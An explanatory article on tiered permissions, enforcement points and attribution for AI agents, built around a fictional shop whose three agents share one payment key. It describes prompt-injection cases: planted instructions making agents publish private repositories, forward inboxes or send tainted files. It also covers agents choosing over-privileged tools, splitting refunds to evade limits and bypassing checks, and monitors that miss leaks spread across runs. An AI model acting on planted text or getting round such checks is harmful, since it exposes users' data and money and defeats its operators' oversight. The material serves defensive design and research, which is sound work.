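# Tiered Permissions for AI Agents and Identifying Which System Acted

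## AI agents, permissions and the question of who acted

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Businesses and public bodies use agents to answer customers, pay bills, change records and run code. To limit what an agent can do, they sort its possible actions into permission tiers, each with one rule. The agent may take some actions freely, some only after an automatic check, some only when a person agrees, and some never. For tiers to work, the organisation must also have settled which rule or which agent prevails when two of them conflict. It must also be able to tell which agent is behind a request, both before the action and, when something goes wrong, long after it.

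### What an agent is and how it acts

Researchers do not agree on what makes a program an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions for inclusion without trying to settle that dispute. The product must make consequential decisions without constant input from its user. It must pursue a broad goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things on a computer as well as converse. It must also handle vague instructions and new tasks. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents in one sentence as systems that decide and act towards complex goals under limited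 human supervision.

Whether an AI system needs a permission scheme depends mostly on whether it can change things. A chatbot that only explains a shop's refund policy hardly needs one, but a chatbot that can also send money does, even if the model behind it is simple.

A tool is a function that the model can request but cannot run itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the process. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the account it runs on. The operator's program sends the model the conversation so far, along with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model can respond with plain text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. The operator's program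 reads the arguments, carries out the operation and sends back the result. The model then either makes another tool call, which repeats the process, or gives a final answer.

Ordinary software always sits between the model's request and its effect in the world. An operator can put an enforcement point there, meaning software outside the model that allows or blocks a tool call. Operators do not control this step for every tool. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a couple of other tools on its own servers, and the operator normally sees what ran only after it has finished. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use involves functions that the operator wrote and runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that a tool call is a proposal, and that whether the system should carry it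 out is a separate decision that the model should not make.

The same mechanism makes "the agent did it" imprecise, because a single action can involve four different parties. A customer asks for something, a model picks the action, a program holding a key carries it out, and an outside service receives the request. The service gets only a network message with a key attached, and that message can look the same whether a model or a thief triggered it.

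### Consequential actions

A consequential action has effects outside the agent's own workspace that are hard or impossible to undo. Sending an email is consequential, while drafting one is not. An agent can correct a wrong figure in its scratch file, but a payment to a fraudster's bank account may be impossible to recover.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that organisations classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Six cyber security agencies from five countries issued the guidance jointly, and one of the two American agencies, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. Its examples of damaging errors are system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. It specifically recommends holding requests to delete logs until a person approves them. One of its hypothetical scenarios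 shows why. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions cover both tasks, so it does both and deletes part of the evidence.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. Reading a file changes nothing, but no one can recall private data once an agent has passed it to a stranger. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported attack on a coding assistant, in which a malicious instruction planted in a public code repository could steer the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The harm came from combining access to private data, exposure to a stranger's text and a channel to the outside. A rule that checks one tool call at a time can therefore miss a consequential action made up of several calls that each look harmless.

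Products already require approval for some actions, but they differ on which ones. Using public documentation up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that stop for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. They also found three command-line agents for developers that ask for confirmation before editing a file or executing a command.

### Authentication, authorization and attribution

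Three words recur in discussions of control over agents, and they are easy to confuse. For example, an office might have a scheduling agent that manages calendars.

Authentication is checking that a requester is what it claims to be. When the calendar service receives a request with a signed token, it verifies the signature to check that the request came from the scheduling agent. The token is a credential, which is a secret or signed token that an agent presents to show what it is or what it may do.

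Authorization is deciding whether a requester may do a given thing. Suppose the scheduling agent authenticates properly, then requests the finance director's appointments on behalf of a junior employee. The service refuses because the agent may read only the calendar of the employee it is serving. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

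Attribution means establishing, after an action, which system took it and who is responsible for that system. For example, if someone notices that a board meeting disappeared from the calendar a month earlier, an administrator has to work out whether the scheduling agent, another agent or a person deleted it, and who was responsible.

Attribution involves identifying both the agent that acted and its operator, and which is harder depends on who is investigating. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the term for linking harmful behaviour in the outside world to the operator who controls the agent. The owner of a website attacked by an unknown agent faces this problem. A company investigating its own agents already knows the operator, but has to work out which agent acted.

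Computer security has long had to identify people and automated services, but it is less clear whether the old methods carry over to AI agents. Booth and colleagues treat identification, authentication, authorization and auditing separately and ask the public questions about each, including what would count as strong authentication for an agent. A national standards body was still collecting answers to that question in February 2026.

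### Least privilege

The classic precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues illustrate it with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. If the user gives the agent an older type of access token with the usual broad setting, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in one repository. A narrower token would have stopped the attack on private repositories described above.

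Organisations rarely manage this. The same paper cites one vendor's analysis, in which accounts in cloud systems used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but agents act through the same accounts. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a coding agent inherits whatever credentials are in its developer's environment, which may include keys to servers, code repositories and cloud accounts.

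Excess access is more dangerous when given to an AI agent than to a conventional program, which does only what its code specifies. An agent reads emails, web pages and documents that outsiders wrote, and any of them may contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection, and a successful injection can make the agent do anything it has permission to do.

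Agents can't be relied on to choose a less privileged tool when a more powerful one is available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

Least privilege is hard to apply in practice because an agent's tasks change. A coding assistant that summarises issues today may need write access tomorrow to repair a failing build. An access list that covers every job grants more than most jobs need, while one that covers a single job makes the agent repeatedly ask its user for more access. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed.

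### One shop, three agents, one key

A hypothetical online shop runs three agents that use the same key to access its payment service. The support agent talks to customers and may make small refunds, the billing agent makes payments, and the security agent freezes customer accounts that show signs of fraud. A customer asks the support agent for a £4,000 refund. Meanwhile, the security agent has detected signs that someone else has taken over this customer's account.

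The shop is fictitious, but each part of the example is ordinary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an attacker who breaks into a component of a customer-support agent and then moves to the neighbouring agents for billing and refunds. They also say that attackers exploit keys shared among several agents. What an attacker can do with such a key depends on the payment service. According to *Restricted API keys*, part of the payment company Stripe's documentation, any person, agent or system that has an account's standard secret key can do anything in that account, including issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts.

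Four questions follow from the customer's message.

It is unclear which tier the £4,000 refund falls in. The support agent is allowed to refund small sums, and £4,000 is presumably not small. The shop might forbid the refund, require a person to approve it, or have the request passed to the billing agent, which may handle payments of this size routinely. It is also unclear whether a suspected takeover should move the refund to a stricter tier.

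**Which rule and which agent prevail?** The shop owes honest customers their money, and it should not send money to thieves. A freeze only helps if it takes effect before the payment goes out. But if the suspicion is wrong, the shop has locked out a customer to whom it may owe £4,000.

The payment service needs a way to tell which agent sent a request. If it receives a request for £4,000 with the shop's key, the request might come from the billing agent doing its job or from the support agent acting outside its role.

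If an agent sends a payment and the real customer complains the next morning, the shop will want to know which agent sent it, who requested it and which rule allowed it.

The shared key causes problems both before and after an agent acts. Before the action, the key has to carry every permission that any of the three agents needs. The payment service cannot tell the support agent from the billing agent, so it cannot give the support agent fewer permissions. The limit on refunds then exists only in the shop's own software around the support agent. If that software fails or is bypassed, the payment service will accept a request for £4,000 that the agent should never have made. The service also cannot give the security agent's objection priority over the billing agent's payment, because both appear to come from the same caller.

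The payment service's records show that the shop's key was used to pay £4,000 at a certain minute, but any of the three agents, or anyone who stole the key, could have made the payment. Surapani and colleagues say that attribution becomes impossible when a service sees only a generic key. They are writing about unregistered agents, and a shop that keeps good records of its own may still be able to tell which agent acted, but not from the key. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly observes that passing secrets around in multi-agent systems makes both least privilege and traceability hard to maintain. If the shop cancels the key to stop one misbehaving agent, it also stops the other two.

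No payment service forces this arrangement on the shop. Stripe offers restricted keys, which it recommends especially for AI agents, and advises customers to create one for each service. The shop can set each key to "None", "Read" or "Write" for every kind of record in the account, and each key has its own log of requests. In guidance last updated in August 2026, Stripe adds that these keys can expire and can be limited to approved internet addresses. With three keys, the shop could let the security agent look at payments without making any, and could at least see from the logs whose key was used to send the £4,000. But "Write" doesn't limit the amount, so as far as that setting goes, an agent that may refund £20 may also refund £4,000.

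## Sorting actions into permission tiers

The shop has to set its own cutoff between small and large refunds, and more generally it needs a way to decide which permission tier each action belongs in. Published schemes assign tiers mainly by how much damage an action could do.

### What makes an action risky

The most common criterion is reversibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and agents should hand tasks to one another. It classes making a financial trade and deleting a database as irreversible, and flagging a database entry as reversible.

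But a single scale leaves out a good deal, as Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before any confirmation arrives. If the agent pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice. If it asks for a refund instead and the first payment never went through, the supplier would return money it never received. So it also matters whether an action is safe to repeat and whether the agent can find out if it happened. Deleting a file is hard to undo but safe to repeat, while a payment between two branches of one company is easy to undo but unsafe to repeat.

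Reach is the number of people or systems an action could affect. Correcting one customer's address has little reach, but editing the invoice template used for every customer has a lot.

The sensitivity of the data matters even when an action only reads it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) rates tools that send, delete, share, pay or update as medium or high risk and every read-only tool as low risk, so reading the bank details of the shop's customers would count as low risk despite their sensitivity.

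Money is the easiest criterion to apply because an operator can set a numerical limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of transactions by agents that have not yet earned much trust.

Effects on outsiders are harder to assess because outsiders may react before anyone can undo the action. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, a company sends a supplier an offer, then withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds, but it doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. The only general protection is to control whether and when outsiders see the offer.

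*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agents whose permissions exceed the trust they deserve, describes a real case from December 2025. Users of the Doubao AI phone reportedly found their accounts frozen on services such as WeChat and Alipay. The phone's agent had been tapping the screen faster than any human could to grab tickets and flash-sale goods. The phone's permissions allowed every tap, but the other companies' anti-bot systems flagged the customers as bots.

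### Taking the worst score

An operator with several criteria has to combine them somehow. Shi and colleagues score an action on the confidentiality of its data, on how hard it is to reverse and on how far its effects could spread, then take the highest score:

R = max(confidentiality risk, reversibility risk, scope risk)

The score measures impact only. An unlikely disaster counts as much as a likely one.

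Suppose the shop scores the £4,000 refund at 0.1 for confidentiality because it reveals almost nothing, 0.2 for scope because it affects one account, and 0.9 for reversibility. The maximum is 0.9, and the mean is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.4.

Shi and colleagues decide how to handle an action by dividing a trust score by its risk score. Trust is at most 1 and depends on how reliable the agent's information and tools are at that moment. If the ratio is high, the action runs; if it is middling, a person decides; and if it is low, the system blocks it. One of their worked cases uses a safety threshold of 1.2. Even with complete trust, calculating the refund's risk with the maximum gives a ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, so the refund cannot run unattended. Using the mean gives 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, so the refund is issued without review. At that threshold, no action with a risk above about 0.83 can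 run unattended.

The maximum suits irreversible acts because a low score on one criterion doesn't repair the damage on another. If the £4,000 refund goes to a thief, the money is lost even though no data leaked. The mean also makes an action look safer when low-scoring criteria are added. Adding two criteria that both score zero lowers the refund's mean to 0.24 but leaves its maximum at 0.9.

But the rule can be much too strict. Shi and colleagues give the top irreversibility score to actions with external side effects, such as sending an email or deleting logs. Taken literally, this gives a routine shipping notification the same irreversibility score as the destruction of audit records. The rule also treats an action that scores 0.9 on one criterion the same as one that scores 0.9 on all of them.

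Their analysis of the Doubao phone has the same problem. They set the risk at 0.9 because the taps were in payment and social apps and involved placing orders. They set one component of trust at 0.2 because the taps were inhumanly fast. The ratio is then (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.2, so the system blocks the taps. If the agent tapped at a normal speed, that component would rise to 1, but the ratio would still be only 1.0, so with these scores the phone could not buy a ticket unattended at any speed. Shi and colleagues chose the scores by hand to illustrate the method, so the case doesn't show how well it would work on a real phone.

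A finer scale for irreversibility would help more than going back to the mean. The formula has no separate score for money, but Shi and colleagues define irreversibility by the cost of restoring the earlier state, and that cost can be financial. The shop can easily absorb a £20 loss, so it could reasonably score a £20 refund at 0.2 and keep 0.9 for the £4,000 one.

### Simpler schemes

Some designs sort actions into tiers without scoring them. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents that has two tiers. The agent can use internal tools, such as those that search its memory or pass work to another agent, without asking the user. By default, it needs the user's consent for each call to an external tool, a category that includes file operations, calls to outside services and anything the user has installed.

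This is easy to understand and needs no judgement about individual actions, but it sorts only by reach, so reading a file and erasing it fall in the same tier. The boundary between internal and external tools is also less clear than it looks. Zhu and colleagues justify the free tier by saying that internal tools cannot affect outside systems, yet their list of built-in tools that need no approval includes one for delivering outbound messages. That is harmless if the messages only go to the user's own chat, but a message to anyone else affects an outsider.

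*Intelligent AI Delegation* sorts actions by stakes instead. For routine tasks that are reversible and not critical, an agent can hold a standing permission, earned through, for example, membership of an organisation, a safety certification or a good enough reputation. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it gets access only for the duration of a task that requires it, with a person's approval where appropriate. Tomašev and colleagues also consider how easy the result is to verify, which most schemes leave out. Their framework is a proposal and leaves the operator to decide what counts as critical, while the SemaClaw rule is cruder but a programmer can implement it in an afternoon.

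### Tiers for actions and tiers for agents

An operator could also assign a single tier to the whole agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 2 they share the planning and the work. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the user for their preferences and expertise. At level 4 the user is only an approver, whom the agent contacts when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to take a consequential action. At level 5 the user can watch the agent, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

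An agent's autonomy level describes how its developers designed it to work with people, not what it can do. For example, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and almost no power to cause harm. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise separates whether an action can be undone, which depends on the action, from whether a person must approve it, which depends on the autonomy design. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels in a method for sorting whole agents by risk.

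An agent's level therefore provides little information about any particular action. A level 4 agent is supposed to ask before consequential actions, but someone still has to decide which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard to do reliably. Levels also go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed, so a shop that gave its support agent a new refund tool would have to apply again.

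Action tiers have the opposite weakness, because they ignore who is acting. A refund request from a well-tested billing agent gets the same treatment as one from a support agent that has just read a stranger's message. Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent more freedom as its reputation grows, but they note that an agent could inflate its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk jobs. An agent that has issued a thousand £10 refunds without error has not shown much about how it would handle one for £4,000.

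### Small refunds that add up

Suppose the support agent may issue refunds of up to £50 without asking. It could pay out £4,000 in eighty £50 refunds without breaking the rule.

The same thing can happen without any fraud. In Trofimov and Novikov's main example, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

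*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, but whether the file is acceptable depends on what went into it several steps earlier. A request to approve sending one file doesn't show that history. The paper proposes that software record tool calls and where each file's contents came from, without ever relying on the agent's own account.

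For refunds, a running total is enough. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement point where a permission can have a limit per call, a cumulative limit, a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. The shop could allow £50 per refund and £500 per day, so the agent would have to stop after ten £50 refunds in a day. If the software cannot read an amount in a request, the permission doesn't cover that request.

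Budgets have costs of their own:

- Zhang and colleagues deduct the amount when the software approves a call, before the call runs, so a refund that then fails has still used up part of the budget.
- An early call can use up authority that a legitimate later step needs. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such limits, warns that even a change that loosens the rules can break a working process in this way.
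- Agents repeat themselves. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) reports on 10,152 agent runs, in which agents that could not tell whether a call had succeeded frequently made an equivalent call again. Single-use approvals don't prevent this if the agent gets a fresh one each time, so the limit has to belong to the refund itself.

The shop must also decide whether each budget applies to a conversation, a customer or an agent. A customer can get around a per-conversation budget by opening a new chat. Separate budgets for the support agent and the billing agent work only if the shop can tell their requests apart, which it can't do at the payment service because both agents use the same key.

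Some harmful combinations of actions don't show up in any running total. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. Suppose it offers different meeting times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential job interview or an ordinary meeting. The user really is free at every time it offers, but the pattern of offers reveals which kind of appointment the user has.

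Their rule for this case compares two runs of the agent, t and t′. If the two runs have the same stated purpose and the same permitted information (here, which slots are free), they must disclose the same thing:

purpose(t) = purpose(t′) and permitted(t) = permitted(t′) ⇒ disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)

A single run always agrees with itself, so no run can break this rule alone. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never flags an innocent run will therefore never flag a violation of this rule, however capable the monitor is. In one test, nine language models acting as judges almost always approved the individual steps of such a violation, but flagged it when shown the two runs together.

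The proof covers only monitors that never raise a false alarm. A monitor that blocked every message after the assistant had read the private reasons would catch the leak, but it would also block many legitimate scheduling messages. Pandey and colleagues also found that a monitor can catch other combinations within a single run. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent built on an openly available model took steps that were individually permitted but together exceeded its user's consent. A guard that only compared each step with the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the combination of steps stopped the problem completely. A monitor could catch the eighty refunds in the same way, provided the shop keeps one history for all of them.

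### A harmless command in a dangerous place

A command that deletes everything in the current folder is routine in a scratch folder but disastrous in one that holds a shop's orders. A permission tier based on the command alone will be wrong for one of the two folders.

The risk of an action also depends on what the agent has already done. Model Context Protocol (2026), the blog by the maintainers of a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, gives the example of an email search tool. The tool becomes dangerous in a session where the agent also reads text from strangers and can send data out. The attack on private code repositories relied on this combination.

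The remedy is to attach conditions to the tier. The shop could allow the delete command in test folders and require approval for it elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol post suggests rules such as blocking tools that connect to external systems once a session has accessed private data.

Such conditions also block harmless work. Zhang and colleagues ran eleven harmless file-processing tasks through software that checks where data came from, and six of the tasks met at least one refusal. The sample is small, and the refusals came from the data checks rather than the spending limits, but they suggest that handling exceptions would take a lot of an operator's time.

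Shi and colleagues argue that context checks have a deeper limit. A command that lists the files in a folder may be preparation for a command that deletes them, and predicting everything an arbitrary agent will do next is as hard as the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. No check can therefore be perfect, but an operator can still protect the order records by always requiring approval for deletions in that folder. This rule requires no prediction, though some of the approval requests will be unnecessary.

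### A tool that rates its own risk

The operator did not write every tool its agents use, and may not know what each one does. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's supplier can attach four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches outside systems. A missing hint defaults to the riskier value. Applications are supposed to treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the supplier, since a malicious supplier can mark a tool that deletes the user's files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a hint it can't trust.

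In practice, missing hints are a bigger problem than false ones. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers in the official MCP registry. Suppliers labelled either all of their tools or none.

The cautious default should cover these gaps, but few applications follow it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what 41 open-source applications and developer kits do by default when an agent calls a tool. In 39 of them, a "destructive" label made no difference. Some of these asked the user regardless of the label, but most never asked.

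Written descriptions can't safely replace the hints. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with code for 17,030 tools and found mismatches in 9.93% of them. These were concentrated in certain servers, but 35% of servers had at least one.

The simplest remedy is to apply the default as written and ask about every tool that carries no "safe" label. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect by pairing destructive tools with 25 applications. The share of pairs in which the tool runs with no enforced human approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. In the remaining pairs, suppliers had labelled the destructive tools as safe. But users would face far more unnecessary questions, because the share of pairs in which the application asks about a tool that looked risky but turned out to be harmless would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The 5.4% figure is also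 somewhat low because it leaves out destructive tools that the researchers' software failed to flag. With those included, the figure across all 41 products is at least 10.6%.

The operator can avoid many of those questions by labelling the tools independently. Yao and colleagues had to do this for their own study, which gives some idea of how well it works. Two language models read the tools' source code and agreed in 89% of cases on whether a tool was destructive. Two people then checked a sample, and their verdict matched the models' label on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In every disagreement the models had been too strict, which is the better kind of error. This approach requires access to the code, and the operator has to repeat it whenever a tool changes.

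### Where the £4,000 refund belongs

The £4,000 refund belongs in the tier that requires a person's approval, even though its reach is small and the data involved is harmless. It is far above the support agent's limit, and if the money goes to a thief, the shop will probably not get it back. A flat ban would be wrong because the shop may owe the customer the money. Before a person reviews the request, an automatic check should confirm that the original payment went through, or the shop could refund money it never received.

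The tier should depend on the refund, not on the agent that sends it. Otherwise the support agent could bypass its limit by passing the request to the billing agent.

The suspected account takeover calls for a context condition. The refund should move to the forbidden tier while the suspicion stands, because a staff member who sees only an order number and an amount cannot tell who is asking. It returns to ordinary approval once the shop has confirmed the customer's identity, though this means that a customer who did nothing wrong has to wait.

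## Checking a request and settling conflicts between rules

The shop has decided that a £4,000 refund needs a person's approval, and that no refund may go out while it suspects an account takeover. These decisions have no effect until software applies them to each tool call. The software also needs a way to decide which rule to follow when two conflict.

### From proposal to effect

Suppose the support agent's model asks to run the refund function with an order number, an amount of £4,000 and the reason "faulty goods". No money has moved yet. The enforcement point then does the following:

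1. It holds the call, so nothing runs before there is a decision.
2. It gathers facts: which agent is asking (proved by a credential), which tool it wants, the arguments, and context such as whether the account is under suspicion.
3. It compares those facts with the shop's rules.
4. It returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person".
5. It records the request, the decision and the reason.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a detailed version of this procedure, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed file, its passport, that lists what it may do and its limits. The software checks that the passport is active and lists the requested action, that a policy exists for that kind of action, and that the agent has passed a strict enough identity check. It then applies the policy's rules. If the call fails at any point, the software denies it and gives a reason code. Excluding the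 network trip from the agent, the median decision on the company's servers took 53 milliseconds, which is less time than most tool calls take.

Uchibeke's sample refund policy compares the amount, the currency and a reason code with the agent's limits. The amount is reliable because the payment service will send whatever amount the call contains. The reason code is only a claim by the model, and a model misled by a thief's story will enter an acceptable code. The sample policy also has no rule about whether someone has taken over the customer's account, so the shop would have to add one that uses its own fraud records.

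### Why the check sits outside the model

Text that misleads a model about what to do can also mislead it about whether it has permission. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone without access has tricked the program into using its own legitimate access for them.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, gave three openly available models 54 invented attack tasks each and a full list of tools. The models proposed an unsafe call in 50%, 89% and 93% of the tasks. Separate software compared each proposal with what the user had asked for and accepted none of the unsafe ones.

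A fixed rule also gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, but a model may not. An auditor can read a rule about refunds over £50, but can't tell from a model's weights what it will decide.

The check protects only the calls that pass through it. Uchibeke assumes that the agent's framework, the software that runs the model and its tools, calls the check every time. If the support agent also had a command line and could read the shop's payment key, it could send a refund request straight to the payment service and bypass the check on the refund function. Operators therefore often run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. But a sandbox can't replace the rules. In one of Uchibeke's examples, an agent with a $100 limit tries to charge $500, and the sandbox lets the charge through because the agent is allowed to contact the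 payment service.

### Why the default is to deny

Sooner or later an agent will make a request that no rule covers. For example, the shop might add a tool for issuing gift cards and forget to write a rule for it. If the system allows such requests by default, the shop may not discover the gap until a thief exploits it. Denying them by default costs the shop much less, because it will learn of the gap from a customer's complaint instead.

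The same reasoning applies when part of the check fails. The Open Agent Passport denies a call if the passport has expired, if no policy matches or if the authorization service is unavailable. During development, operators can choose to allow calls when the service is unavailable, and the log records that they did.

Denying by default can block legitimate requests. In Uchibeke's main test, 173 of 2,419 denials came from requests with missing or malformed information. Uchibeke attributes these to attackers sending deliberately broken requests, but in an ordinary shop an honest refund request with a missing field would also be denied. An operator can reduce the number of legitimate requests denied by allowing harmless tools in advance, as long as it has considered what they can reveal as well as what they can change.

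### Fixed rules for every call

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport with a public game. Players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it should not make, with a $5,000 prize for beating the top level. On the first level, where the policy allowed any recipient and set high limits, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). On the top level, all 879 attempts failed.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Uchibeke describes the top level's policy as having no permitted capabilities and a limit of $0, so no one could have made a transfer under it. The game therefore can't show whether a policy can block theft while still allowing payments to customers, and Uchibeke reports no measure of useful work. The players also chose which level to attack. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

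The game does show that players could not use persuasion to get past the software's rules, even after they had convinced the model. But the software also enforces bad policies. The policy at the first level allowed nearly everything, so the check blocked only five of the 586 transfer requests that reached it.

The rules are deliberately simple. They can compare numbers and look up names in a list, but they cannot loop or use outside data, so every check is sure to finish quickly. This simplicity also means that version 1.0 checks each call separately and would let eighty £50 refunds through. Uchibeke plans to add running totals. The specification includes an "ask a person" outcome, but Uchibeke's software does not yet implement it, so the shop would have to build that step for its £4,000 refund.

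### Rules written for each task

A fixed rule is often too loose for one task and too strict for another. Sending an email is necessary when the user asks the agent to "email Alice an update", but it's a warning sign when the user only asked for a summary of unread messages. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a language model to write a new policy for each task.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. Ordinary software then applies the policy without consulting a model:

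call c is allowed ⇔ no "forbid" rule matches c, and at least one "allow" rule matches c

At first, the model that writes the policy is given only the user's request and the list of tools. As the agent works, it learns things that may require changes to the policy. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. One of the emails it then reads contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both the legitimate and the malicious request for more access arrive as text that a tool returned.

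Progent doesn't try to tell them apart. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, the software applies it automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. The comparison has to cover every possible argument, so the software uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can ever be true. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account goes through automatically, but permission to email the stranger doesn't.

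The researchers ran Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with it. On a second test set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran the agents and wrote the policies. To imitate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically. With a careful person reviewing the policies, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so that person would have had little to review.

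Shi, He and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that cause a travel-booking agent to book a different but genuine hotel. Progent can't stop these attacks because the task itself requires booking a hotel.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text could cause an update to loosen those policies. Comparing the old and new policies catches the loosening, but this only helps if whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones.

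A more basic problem for the shop is that Progent assumes the user is honest and that attacks come from elsewhere, such as a web page or an email. The shop's user is a customer, who may be a thief. The model would treat "please refund my £4,000" as a trusted request and write a policy that allows it. A customer-facing agent therefore needs fixed rules that no customer's request can loosen. Progent also has such rules, called generic policies.

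A refusal can also cause trouble if the agent tries to work around it. When Progent blocks a call, by default it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that has read a planted instruction return to its real task. But after a £4,000 refund is refused, the same reply could lead the agent to try several smaller ones.

### Permission limited to the request

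Zhu and Wang also tie permissions to the task, but give the operator's standing rules the final word. Their software turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may touch, any limits and an expiry time. The certificate can only narrow what the operator already allows:

permissions for this request ⪯ the operator's standing permissions

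where ⪯ means "no broader than". The software first hides tools that the request doesn't call for. It then compares each proposed call with the certificate. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a call to create one of 2,350 fails. A customer who asks for £40 back on one order would likewise get a certificate that rules out £4,000, provided the software had read the request correctly.

Zhu and Wang's results show how hard that reading is. They ran three models on 34 invented tasks, three times each. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond what the user had asked for. It held them all for review, so none ran. In 108 legitimate trials, the agents completed no tasks unaided. They produced a draft for a person to review in 36 trials and nothing usable in the rest.

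This experiment had no comparison run without certificates, so it can't show how much of the loss they caused. A scripted test of 176 tasks did include that comparison. The agents completed 43% of the legitimate tasks directly, with or without certificates. The share that ended in either a completed task or a draft fell from 100% without certificates to 86% with certificates written by the researchers. No unsafe action ran in either condition, because the underlying system already turned risky changes into drafts. The certificates helped in this test by reducing the number of dangerous tools the agents saw and by stopping the system from accepting drafts that went beyond the request.

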